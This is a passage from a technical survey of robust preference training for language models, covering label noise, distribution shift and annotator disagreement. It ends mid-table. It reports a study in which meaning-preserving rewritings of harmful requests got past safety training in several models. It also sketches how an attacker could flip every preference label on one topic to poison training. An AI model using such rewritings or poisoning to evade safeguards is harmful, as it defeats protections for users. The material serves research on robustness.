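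Mandal and colleagues removed one source, a collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, from the training data. The ordinary Gemma reward model's accuracy on HHH Alignment fell from 83.3 to 78.2 per cent, though a second ordinary run on the reduced data scored 79.6. Robust training on the reduced data scored 80.6 with a total variation radius of 0.2 and 76.9 with a radius of 0.4. The radius therefore had an effect not much larger than the difference between the two ordinary runs, and there is little sign that reweighting made up for the missing source. When they instead removed a source of chatbot conversations, accuracy on MT Bench did not fall, presumably because the remaining data covered similar material.

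Models generalise to prompts unlike any in their training data, but their usefulness and safety may not generalise equally well. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, using reversible rewritings that keep a text's meaning but look unlike ordinary language. They taught models to work with the rewritten text, through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt, and then compared performance on the original and rewritten versions of the same questions and harmful requests, using 100 items from each test.

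After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini did nearly as well on rewritten questions as on the originals, with scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differing by at most 10 points. But the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose from 13.3 to 74.3 per cent. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had only examples in the prompt, that share rose from 2.3 to 43.0 per cent, while its scores on the ordinary questions differed by at most 7.3 points. For Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the share rose from 0 to 12 per cent.

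Two open models were exceptions. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to about 80 per cent of the requests in either form, and Qwen2.5-7B lost most of its arithmetic ability when the problems were rewritten. The main fine-tuning experiment also included some harmful examples in rewritten form, which probably explains part of the rise for GPT-4.1 mini. But Li and colleagues report that the effect can appear after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and the Gemini and Claude results involved no change to the weights.

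Ordinary users would not send these artificial rewritings. Attackers might, but robustness to attackers concerns a set of individual inputs rather than populations. Still, the study exposes a weakness in how researchers usually test for robustness to shift. If they measure only accuracy on new benchmarks, they can pass a model whose safety training fails on the same kind of input.

A transport set could in principle contain the rewritten prompts, but only if its distance treats texts with the same meaning as close. Distance between embeddings may not capture shared meaning when the text looks unlike ordinary language. Developers who know which rewritings to expect can add examples of them, with the right responses, to the training data. Reweighting can then give those examples more weight.

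### Which shift a joint set covers

For a KL set around the joint distribution, it is easy to calculate how much of each kind of change the single radius allows, because the divergence splits into one term each for prompts, responses and labels:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q_x \,\|\, P_x) + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_{y \mid x} \,\|\, P_{y \mid x})\big] + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_{s \mid x,y} \,\|\, P_{s \mid x,y})\big],$$

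where $y$ stands for the pair of responses and $s$ for the label.

With a radius of 0.15, a shift in the prompts alone can increase a topic's share of the data from 10 to 30 per cent. A shift in the labels alone can reduce the share of annotators who prefer a given response from 73 to 47 per cent, and can do so on every prompt at once. Most developers would regard the second shift as far more serious, but both count equally towards the radius. The worst case is whichever shift does more damage to the current model, so it can change from one update to the next.

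In a finite dataset where each prompt occurs once, each prompt has one recorded label, and reweighting the data cannot reverse it. The set of shifts in the theory includes changes in preference on every prompt, but the algorithm searches only shifts that give some recorded comparisons more weight. The gradient penalty has a similar limit. It allows small changes in the text embeddings but keeps the labels fixed, because a label takes one of two values and has no gradient.

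Exponential weights may have helped the robust models cope with the change from fear to anger, because they give more influence to comparisons with high losses. Some comparisons in the training data favoured the angrier text, and ordinary DPO would have had high losses on them once it had learned the majority preference. The gradient penalty may have helped by keeping the model from fitting the preference for fear too closely. Comparing both robust methods with ordinary DPO at a higher $\beta$, which also constrains the model, would show how much of the benefit comes from the uncertainty set.

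A developer who expects the prompts to change but people's preferences to stay the same has reason to prefer a narrower set. Fixing the response and label factors leaves the whole radius for shifts in the prompts and prevents the worst case from consisting of annotators who reverse their preferences.

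## Labels that are wrong

The methods in this section assume that every comparison has one correct answer and that the dataset sometimes records the wrong one. *RE-PO* (2026) lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile feedback among the causes. Such errors seem to be common. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work estimating the noise in HH-RLHF at more than 25 per cent. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and several of the experiments below use it.

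The simplest model of these errors assumes that each label is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate, regardless of the prompt and responses. The flip rate must be below one half, because above that most labels would be wrong.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

The DPO loss on a recorded comparison with margin $m$ is $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$. Reversing the label changes the margin to $-m$, so the loss becomes $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$.

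Label smoothing hedges on every label. It charges the model mostly for the recorded order and a little for the opposite one:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m.$$

The version for DPO is called conservative DPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) traces to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. The extra term penalizes confidence. The total loss is lowest where $\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon$, which gives a margin of $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. At a flip rate of 0.2, that is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the margin grows past this, training pushes it back down.

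Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss whose average over the coin tosses equals the loss on the correct label. Call it $\hat\ell$. A comparison whose correct margin is $m$ shows up with margin $m$ in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of cases and with margin $-m$ in the rest. The same holds, with the signs exchanged, for a comparison whose correct margin is $-m$. The requirement is therefore a pair of equations:

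$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m) = \ell(m), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(-m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(m) = \ell(-m).$$

Multiplying the left equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the right one by $\varepsilon$, and then subtracting, eliminates $\hat\ell(-m)$ and leaves

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\, m.$$

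Robust DPO minimises the average of this debiased loss. At a flip rate of 0.2, smoothing adds $0.2m$ to the DPO loss and debiasing subtracts $m/3$.

| Margin on the recorded comparison | DPO loss | Smoothed loss | Debiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 2.45 | 4.05 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | −0.95 |

The debiased loss rewards ever larger margins on labels known to be unreliable because the reward on correct labels has to offset the effect of wrong ones. Suppose one label in five is wrong and the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 3. The debiased loss is −0.95 on a correct label and 4.05 on a wrong one. The average is 0.05, which is the DPO loss on a correct label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.65, and reducing the margin to 1.39 would minimise it.

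On average, the flips already turn the plain DPO loss into the smoothed loss. Smoothing on top of this mixes the labels a second time, which raises the effective flip rate from 0.2 to 0.32 and lowers the best margin from 1.39 to 0.75. Debiasing undoes the shrinkage caused by the flips, and the best margin it gives is not always infinite. If 90 per cent of correct labels mark one response as better, as can happen in the Bradley–Terry model, the best margin on clean data is $\log 9$, or 2.20. Flips at a rate of 0.2 would lower the best margin for plain DPO to 1.05, and debiasing restores it to 2.20.

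With unlimited data, all of these losses prefer the same response. They differ more in how they treat a single label, which is all that most comparisons in a preference dataset have. At a flip rate of 0.2, smoothing lowers DPO's weight from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m) - 0.2$. This weight is negative above the best margin, which limits how firmly the model can memorise any label, right or wrong. Debiasing raises the weight to $\sigma(-m) + 1/3$, so robust DPO does not reduce the influence of a mislabelled comparison and instead relies on correctly labelled comparisons nearby to outweigh it. A model flexible enough to fit every comparison separately could lower the debiased loss without limit by raising all the recorded margins, including the wrong ones.

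The guarantee that Chowdhury and colleagues prove excludes this case by assuming a log-linear policy with $d$ coefficients and features that the reference model covers well. The average reward then falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Keeping this bound fixed takes 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 0.2 as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 0.4.

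The proof also assumes that the flip rate is known. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, and a wrong choice leaves some of the bias or adds a new one. If the labels are clean but the developer assumes a rate of 0.2, the loss contains an extra $-m/3$ term for every recorded margin $m$, and there are no flipped labels to cancel it.

Experimental results for robust DPO are mixed. Chowdhury and colleagues found that it beat both plain and conservative DPO on film-review sentiment and on HH-RLHF. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, reversed 30 per cent of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction following, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A GPT judge gave plain DPO a win rate of 56.8 per cent, conservative DPO 60.5 and robust DPO 62.1. But Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization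 with Noisy Preferences*, gave robust DPO the exact rate of the flips they had added and saw no benefit on either of two datasets. One possible reason is that some of the original labels were already wrong. If a quarter of them were, flipping 20 per cent of all labels at random would bring the total to 35 per cent, and a correction for 20 per cent would be too small.

### Up-weighting or down-weighting the hard comparisons

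Distributionally robust DPO, or Dr.DPO, needs no flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, developed it after finding that adjusting $\beta$ could not repair DPO. With 40 per cent of the labels reversed, a lower $\beta$ still left the model well short of one trained on clean labels. The Dr.DPO loss is

$$-\beta' \log\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\ell_i/\beta'} \right),$$

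where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on comparison $i$ and $\beta'$ is a temperature. Differentiating it gives comparison $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$, so a higher loss means a lower weight.

Dr.DPO trains on the most favourable distribution in a KL set around the dataset, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against the worst case. Its formula maximises the average log-likelihood over the set, and a high log-likelihood is a low loss. The KL DPO of Xu and colleagues, which like Dr.DPO has "distributionally robust" in its name, uses the same kind of set but trains on the least favourable distribution. Its weights are proportional to $e^{+\ell_i/\tau}$, while the exponent in Dr.DPO has the opposite sign.

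With both temperatures at 1, the two methods divide the weight among four comparisons as follows.

| DPO loss | Plain DPO | KL DPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 7% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 13% | 23% |
| 2.5 | 25% | 71% | 4% |

These weights multiply DPO's factor of $\sigma(-m)$. Once that factor is included, the last comparison accounts for 45 per cent of the total push on the margins under plain DPO, 84 per cent under KL DPO and 11 per cent under Dr.DPO.

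The last comparison has a loss of 2.5 whether or not its label is correct, so the loss alone can't show whether KL DPO or Dr.DPO is the better choice. KL DPO is better if the comparison is a correctly labelled question from a small group of users, because Dr.DPO will neglect the people whom the model serves worst. If the label is wrong, Dr.DPO is better, because most of KL DPO's update will train the model on an error.

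Knowing the flip rate helps a developer judge whether a high-loss label is wrong. A loss of 2.5 means that the model gives the recorded label an 8 per cent chance of being correct. If that estimate is well calibrated, then by Bayes' rule the label is wrong with probability 0.74 at a flip rate of 0.2, but only 0.19 at a flip rate of 0.02. Developers therefore have reason to up-weight high-loss examples if their labels were carefully checked, and to down-weight them if the labels were cheap. The calibration assumption is weak, because a model is least likely to be calibrated on the rare cases that KL DPO is meant to protect.

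Whether down-weighting helps also depends on the stage of training. Zhu, Wei and colleagues prove that, under random flips, mild down-weighting brings the average gradient closer to what clean labels would give whenever the flip rate exceeds the average of $\sigma(-m)$ over correctly labelled comparisons. At the start of training, all margins are zero and that average is one half, so no flip rate below one half meets the condition. By their account, down-weighting then removes more good signal than bad. With a flip rate of 0.2 and equal margins, the condition holds once the margins pass 1.39. By then the model has fitted most of the correct labels, and the wrong ones make up a growing part of the gradient.

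*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a signal other than the loss to weight comparisons. The method moves the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, measures how far each comparison's margin falls, and gives less weight to the comparisons whose margins fall furthest. In a test with 20 per cent of the labels reversed, after one pass through the data, reversed labels made up 30 per cent of the fifth of comparisons with the lowest weights and 17 per cent of the fifth with the highest. The signal therefore carries some information about label errors, but most of the comparisons it down-weights are correctly labelled.

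### Losses on which random flips cancel

Nishimori and colleagues avoid both the flip rate and the reweighting by changing the loss function. They use symmetric losses, for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ equals some constant $K$ at every margin. The average loss under random flips is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\big(K - \ell(m)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K.$$

When the sum $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is constant, label flips only scale down the clean loss and add a constant, so the same model minimizes the loss at every flip rate below one half. DPO's logistic loss lacks this property because the sum grows with the size of the margin $m$.

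The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-m)$, is one symmetric loss. It is the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded label. At a temperature of 1, $e^{-\ell_i}$ equals $\sigma(m_i)$, so Dr.DPO maximises the logarithm of the average of $\sigma(m_i)$, while minimising the sigmoid loss maximises that average directly. Their gradients on any batch therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length. The argument about cancelling flips thus explains why Dr.DPO can work against random errors at that temperature, even though such errors don't match its worst-case description.

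Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimising a symmetric loss preserves the order of the true rewards, but it does not recover their sizes. The sigmoid loss, for example, is lowest at an infinite margin whether 51 or 99 per cent of correct labels favour a response. This is harmless when each comparison has one correct answer, but less attractive when a 51 to 49 split reflects a real difference of opinion.

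To test the losses, Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4o-mini then compared the model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the model's win rates in per cent.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 60.2 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 54.4 |
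| Robust DPO, given the added rate | 60.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss's performance barely drops until 40 per cent of the labels are reversed. It also leads DPO by three points with no added flips, which may mean that UltraFeedback already contains errors or that the loss trains better at these settings. On HH-RLHF its lead was smaller, at 2.5 points with 40 per cent of the labels flipped.

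Of the methods so far, only robust DPO needs the true flip rate as an input. Conservative DPO also takes a rate, but developers can tune it as a smoothing strength. Dr.DPO replaces the rate with a temperature, $\beta'$, which matters almost as much. In the four-comparison example, lowering $\beta'$ from 2 to 0.5 cuts the weight of the hardest comparison from 11 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The sigmoid loss has no such setting.

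### Doubting the label and nothing else

DPO-PRO, short for DPO with preference robustness, returns to a genuine worst case but restricts it to the labels. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that developers choose the prompts and responses themselves, so the uncertainty that more data cannot remove lies in the preferences. Their method expects a soft score $q$ for each comparison, meaning an estimated probability that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$. A chi-squared set of radius $\rho$ around this score contains every probability $p$ with

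$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

The worst case is the end of this interval that contradicts the model. If the model favours $y_1$, it is $q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$, or zero if that is negative. No search is necessary, and apart from that cutoff the robust loss is

$$q\,\ell(m) + (1-q)\,\ell(-m) + \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\;|m|,$$

where $m$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The last term is again a price on confidence, and it is highest where the score is near one half. At a radius of 0.1, a score of 0.95 lowers the best margin from 2.94 to 2.00, and a score of 0.7 lowers it from 0.85 to 0.22. For any score between 0.35 and 0.65 the best margin is zero, so the comparison gives the model no reason to depart from the reference model. Every comparison keeps its share of the data, so DPO-PRO does not have to decide whether a high loss means a rare case or a mistake.

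DPO-PRO depends on soft scores. With ordinary binary labels, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest obtaining soft scores by averaging several annotators' votes, asking a language model to judge the same pair repeatedly, or using a reward model's output. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, the score is near 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO offers almost no protection against the mistake.

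Kim and colleagues tested the method by training Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. They treated a reward model's preferences as correct and mixed each score with its opposite at a rate of 0.3 or 0.6. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses, giving these win rates in per cent.

| Method | No noise | Rate 0.3 | Rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
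| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO led only at a noise rate of 0.6, where the mixing had reversed every preference. All the scores then lay between 0.4 and 0.6, so with a radius of 0.1 the best margin was zero on every comparison. DPO-PRO's advantage came from learning little from the reversed preferences, and it did not recover the correct ones. At the more realistic rate of 0.3, Dr.DPO did best. When a reward model did the scoring, DPO-PRO with the two smaller radii also led without noise, but it still trailed both other methods at 0.3.

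Their other test concerns a maternal health programme run by the nonprofit ARMMAN, which can phone only a limited number of mothers each week. A language model reads an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" and writes a formula that determines who gets a call. Without added noise, plain DPO had a win rate of 55.0 per cent, compared with 40.0 for Dr.DPO and 35.3 for DPO-PRO. At a noise rate of 0.3, the order reversed, with DPO-PRO at 63.9 per cent, Dr.DPO at 54.8 and plain DPO at 45.0.

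The apparent drop in performance from robust training on good labels did not hold up when the same team reran the task with a smaller model in a later version of the work, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025). The earlier result was already strange, because DPO-PRO had improved by almost 29 points when its training data got worse. In the rerun without noise, plain DPO won 15.4 per cent of comparisons, Dr.DPO 15.9, and DPO-PRO between 13.5 and 17.7 depending on the radius. When scored with human-designed formulas, DPO-PRO beat both at every radius, with and without noise, and all the methods scored higher with noise than without. Kim and colleagues suggest that the labels, which came from a language model, were already poor, and that the added noise kept the models from fitting accidental patterns in them.

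### How much noise ordinary training tolerates

In some cases plain DPO needs no correction. Im and Li prove this for a simplified setting in which each prompt calls for one of two answers. The model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each answer. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Labels flip at random with rate $\varepsilon$, and training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong is at most

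$$c\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad \text{as long as} \quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $c$ is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in the bound on errors. It only determines whether the bound applies, and with enough data the bound applies at any rate below one half.

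Intuitively, a correct label pulls the model in the right direction and a wrong one pulls it back, so the net pull is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. The random error in an average over $N$ labels shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. For the net pull to exceed this error, $N$ has to grow at least like $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so a flip rate of 0.4 requires sixteen times as many labels as a rate of 0.1. The guarantee for robust DPO contains the same factor, so debiasing does not remove the need for more data. Accuracy falls roughly linearly towards chance as the flip rate approaches one half.

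Im and Li checked the pattern on Anthropic's collection of statements of attitudes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average representations of statements for and against a "desire to remove safety precautions" are 5.1 units apart. For a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents who cannot communicate), the distance is 18.3, and accuracy held up to a higher rate of flipped labels. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated both attitudes more widely and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and was less robust. Im and Li therefore recommend measuring the separation before training and using a noise-aware method such as Dr.DPO where it is small. Real responses are long texts rather than single answers, so the distance is at best a rough guide.

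### Errors that follow a pattern

It is optimistic to assume that label errors are independent coin tosses. An annotator may, for example, reverse labels more often when the better response appears second on the screen. Nishimori and colleagues show that this asymmetry disappears in preference data, because swapping the two responses and reversing the label describes the same comparison. If the first response is truly better in 80 per cent of pairs, and annotators never err on those but err half the time on the rest, the effect is the same as if every label had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped.

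Averaging the two rates is valid only when the errors do not depend on the content of the responses. Nishimori and colleagues also describe an annotator who systematically prefers text from GPT-4 to text from GPT-3, whatever its quality. If the two models have recognisable styles, this annotator's errors depend on content, and a model trained on the labels can learn the style as though it were the preference. They list such errors as a limitation of their analysis.

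Near ties are another source of patterned errors, since people make more mistakes when two responses are almost equally good. Zhu, Wei and colleagues compared these errors with random flips on HH-RLHF, at a noise level of 0.4. Plain DPO had a win rate of about 53 per cent under both. Dr.DPO's win rate was 61.8 per cent with random flips and 58.5 per cent with near-tie errors. Their own method, which gives less weight to individual tokens where the rejected response is unusually probable compared with the chosen one, fell from 65.9 to 62.5 per cent. Wrong labels on near ties are harder for these methods to detect because they do not produce a large loss.

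Consistent errors are the hardest for these methods to handle. Cho and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF with labels reversed either at random or to favor shorter responses. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Labels reversed | DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, flips by length |
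|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 51.7 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 |

Dr.DPO is better than DPO at every rate of random flips. When labels are flipped by length, it falls below DPO from a rate of 20 per cent onwards, and below chance. A likely explanation is that the model soon learns the rule that shorter is better. The mislabelled comparisons then have low losses, while correct labels that contradict the rule have high ones, so Dr.DPO gives them less weight. The sigmoid loss should share this weakness because it is closely related to Dr.DPO. The method of Cho and colleagues declined more gradually, to 58.3 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent, but it did no better than DPO when 40 per cent of the labels were reversed.

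In the strictest model of corruption, an attacker sees the whole dataset and then alters a fixed fraction of it in any way. None of the guarantees above covers this. Im and Li discuss a milder version, in which the attacker controls at most $N^c$ of $N$ comparisons for some $c$ below 1, so the share shrinks as the dataset grows. With $c = 0.5$ and 10,000 comparisons, the attacker controls at most 100 labels, or 1 per cent. They expect the error bound to get worse but do not prove by how much.

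Flipping 1 per cent of the labels can be enough to control a topic. If questions about medicine doses make up 1 per cent of the data, an attacker can reverse every label on them. The overall flip rate is then 0.01, so robust DPO corrects each loss by only about $0.01m$. Symmetric losses work only if fewer than half the labels on the comparisons concerned are flipped, and here all of them are. Dr.DPO can give the reversed labels less weight while they conflict with the model's preferences, but no correct labels on the topic remain to maintain that conflict. Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether an attacker reversed them or the annotators sincerely hold the opposite view.

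## Annotators who disagree

Suppose 70 per cent of the labels on a pair of responses favour A and 30 per cent favour B. Perhaps everyone prefers A and the labels for B are mistakes. Perhaps 30 per cent of the annotators hold values that make B the better response. Or perhaps every annotator would choose A seven times in ten, as the Bradley–Terry model implies for a reward gap of 0.85. If each person labels the pair once and the dataset does not record who gave which label, the data would look the same under all three explanations. More labels of this kind would make the 70 per cent estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

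Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the pooled preference as a weighted average over groups,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta_u\, P_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),$$

where $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the annotators and $P_u$ is the probability within that group. Shares of 0.7 and 0.3 with probabilities of 1 and 0 give 0.7, and so does a single unanimous group with a flip rate of 0.3.

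Recording who gave each label helps distinguish disagreement from random error. Suppose two comparisons raise the same issue. If 30 per cent of labels are random errors, an annotator gives the minority answer on both with probability 0.09. If 30 per cent of annotators belong to a group with different values, that probability is 0.30. But an annotator who always prefers longer answers is just as consistent as one with a considered minority view, so deciding which of them is mistaken takes a judgement about what the labels are for.

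Annotators' reasons can also be evidence of why they disagree. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that led them to the label. In 58 per cent of the pairs where one annotator chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", more than half of the words marked by either annotator were marked by both. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. These annotators had evidently read the post but disagreed about where offensive becomes hateful. Still, Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to separate such differences from noise.

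### Three responses and two groups

Now suppose the disagreement is real and a third response, C, is a tolerable compromise. The table shows how much each response is worth to each group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Maximising average utility leads to A. A worst-group objective, which trains for the group that fares worst, leads to C.

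A noise correction also leads to A, but it ignores the minority's utility altogether. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, 70 per cent of the labels for each pair favour A over C, C over B, and A over B. A unanimous population that ranks the responses A, C, B would produce the same labels at a flip rate of 0.3. The debiased loss for that rate would therefore treat the minority's views as labelling errors and remove them.

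If C were worth 0.8 to both groups, it would have the highest average utility. But everyone would still rank the three responses as before, so the labels and the result of the noise correction would not change. Averaging labels therefore differs from averaging utilities, because a label records which response someone prefers but not how strongly.

### One reward model for each group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, fits a separate reward function for each group. The groups need not be known in advance. Starting from several reward models, the algorithm assigns each annotator to the model that best explains that person's labels, refits every model on the comparisons of its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The language model then solves

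$$\max_\theta\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$. In practice, each update finds the group whose average reward is currently lowest and trains on that group's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. A single reward model fitted to pooled labels learns the weighted average of the groups' preferences. They prove a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of one tailored to a particular group. The bound grows with how distinctive the group is and shrinks as its share of the annotators rises. They illustrate this with GPT-2 and film reviews, where most annotators wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced very positive reviews and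 ignored length.

When groups want opposite things, any single policy must disappoint at least one of them. Response C, for example, is 0.4 short of each group's favourite. The theorem does not show that MaxMin-RLHF avoids this shortfall, and the worst-group objective changes only who bears it.

The arbitrary constants that distort robust reinforcement learning over prompts are a problem here too. If the minority's fitted scores all happen to be 3 points higher, the minority may never have the lowest reward, and its scores then have no effect on training. One fix is to subtract each group's average score for the reference model's responses from that group's scores. The objective then helps the group that has gained least from training, which differs slightly from helping the group that is worst off.

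### Reweighting the groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to DPO. Their method is group robust preference optimisation. Its initials, GRPO, also stand for group relative policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that has nothing to do with groups of people. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average DPO loss on the comparisons from group $g$. The objective is

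$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\alpha}\; \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1.$$

The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, including a population made up entirely of the smallest one.

The algorithm draws a comparison at random and multiplies the weight $\alpha_g$ of the comparison's group $g$ by $e^{\eta \ell N/N_g}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the comparison, $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the size of the dataset and $N_g$ is the number of comparisons from the group. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being drawn less often. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.7 and 0.3, with $\eta = 0.01$. The group with the higher loss has about 60 per cent of the weight after 100 updates and 88 per cent after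 500.

Reweighting groups is less vulnerable to label errors than reweighting single comparisons, because one mislabelled example cannot dominate an update if the rest of its group is easy to fit, although a group with many bad labels still can.

Ramesh and colleagues also add a description of the group to each prompt, so the model can give A to the majority and B to the minority instead of C. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, fitting one group's prompts would not affect the fit to another's, and ordinary DPO would reach the same solution. The group weights matter because the groups share one set of model weights and some have little data.

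In experiments on opinion data from groups around the world, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the gaps in loss between groups. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They also tested a compromise between optimizing for the worst group and optimizing for the average.

A group's loss can be high even when the model serves the group well. If a group's members split 60 to 40 on every comparison, even a perfect model of their preferences has a loss of 0.67, compared with 0.20 if they split 95 to 5. The objective can therefore put nearly all its weight on the more divided group even after the model has learned that group's preferences perfectly. Measuring each group's loss against its own lowest achievable value would avoid this, but developers would have to estimate that value.

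### Minorities with few labels

A worst-group objective can only help a minority if the algorithm can estimate the minority's preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell, and the minority's results came close to the majority's only once that share reached roughly 20 per cent.

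This happens because the reward models are fitted separately. The error of a model fitted to $N_u$ comparisons shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$. If a minority supplies 1 per cent of a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model is fitted to only 100, and the error bound is ten times what the full dataset would give. The max-min step then optimises for this poor estimate.

Mukherjee and colleagues observe that groups rarely disagree about everything. In their method, the groups' reward models share a layer that converts the features of a response into a small number of traits, and each group has its own weights on those traits. All the comparisons train the shared layer, so only a few weights have to be learned from the minority's labels. They state an error bound for every group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This bound is too optimistic for the smallest groups, because a group's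 weights can only be learned from its own labels.

They tested the method on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority valued brevity, and the minority valued positive sentiment with some brevity. For the mathematics, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted long, questioning explanations, though both groups gave some weight to correct answers. The table shows the minority's average score, which was 0.81 on the reviews and about 0.41 on the mathematics when training used the true group rewards.

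| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared layer |
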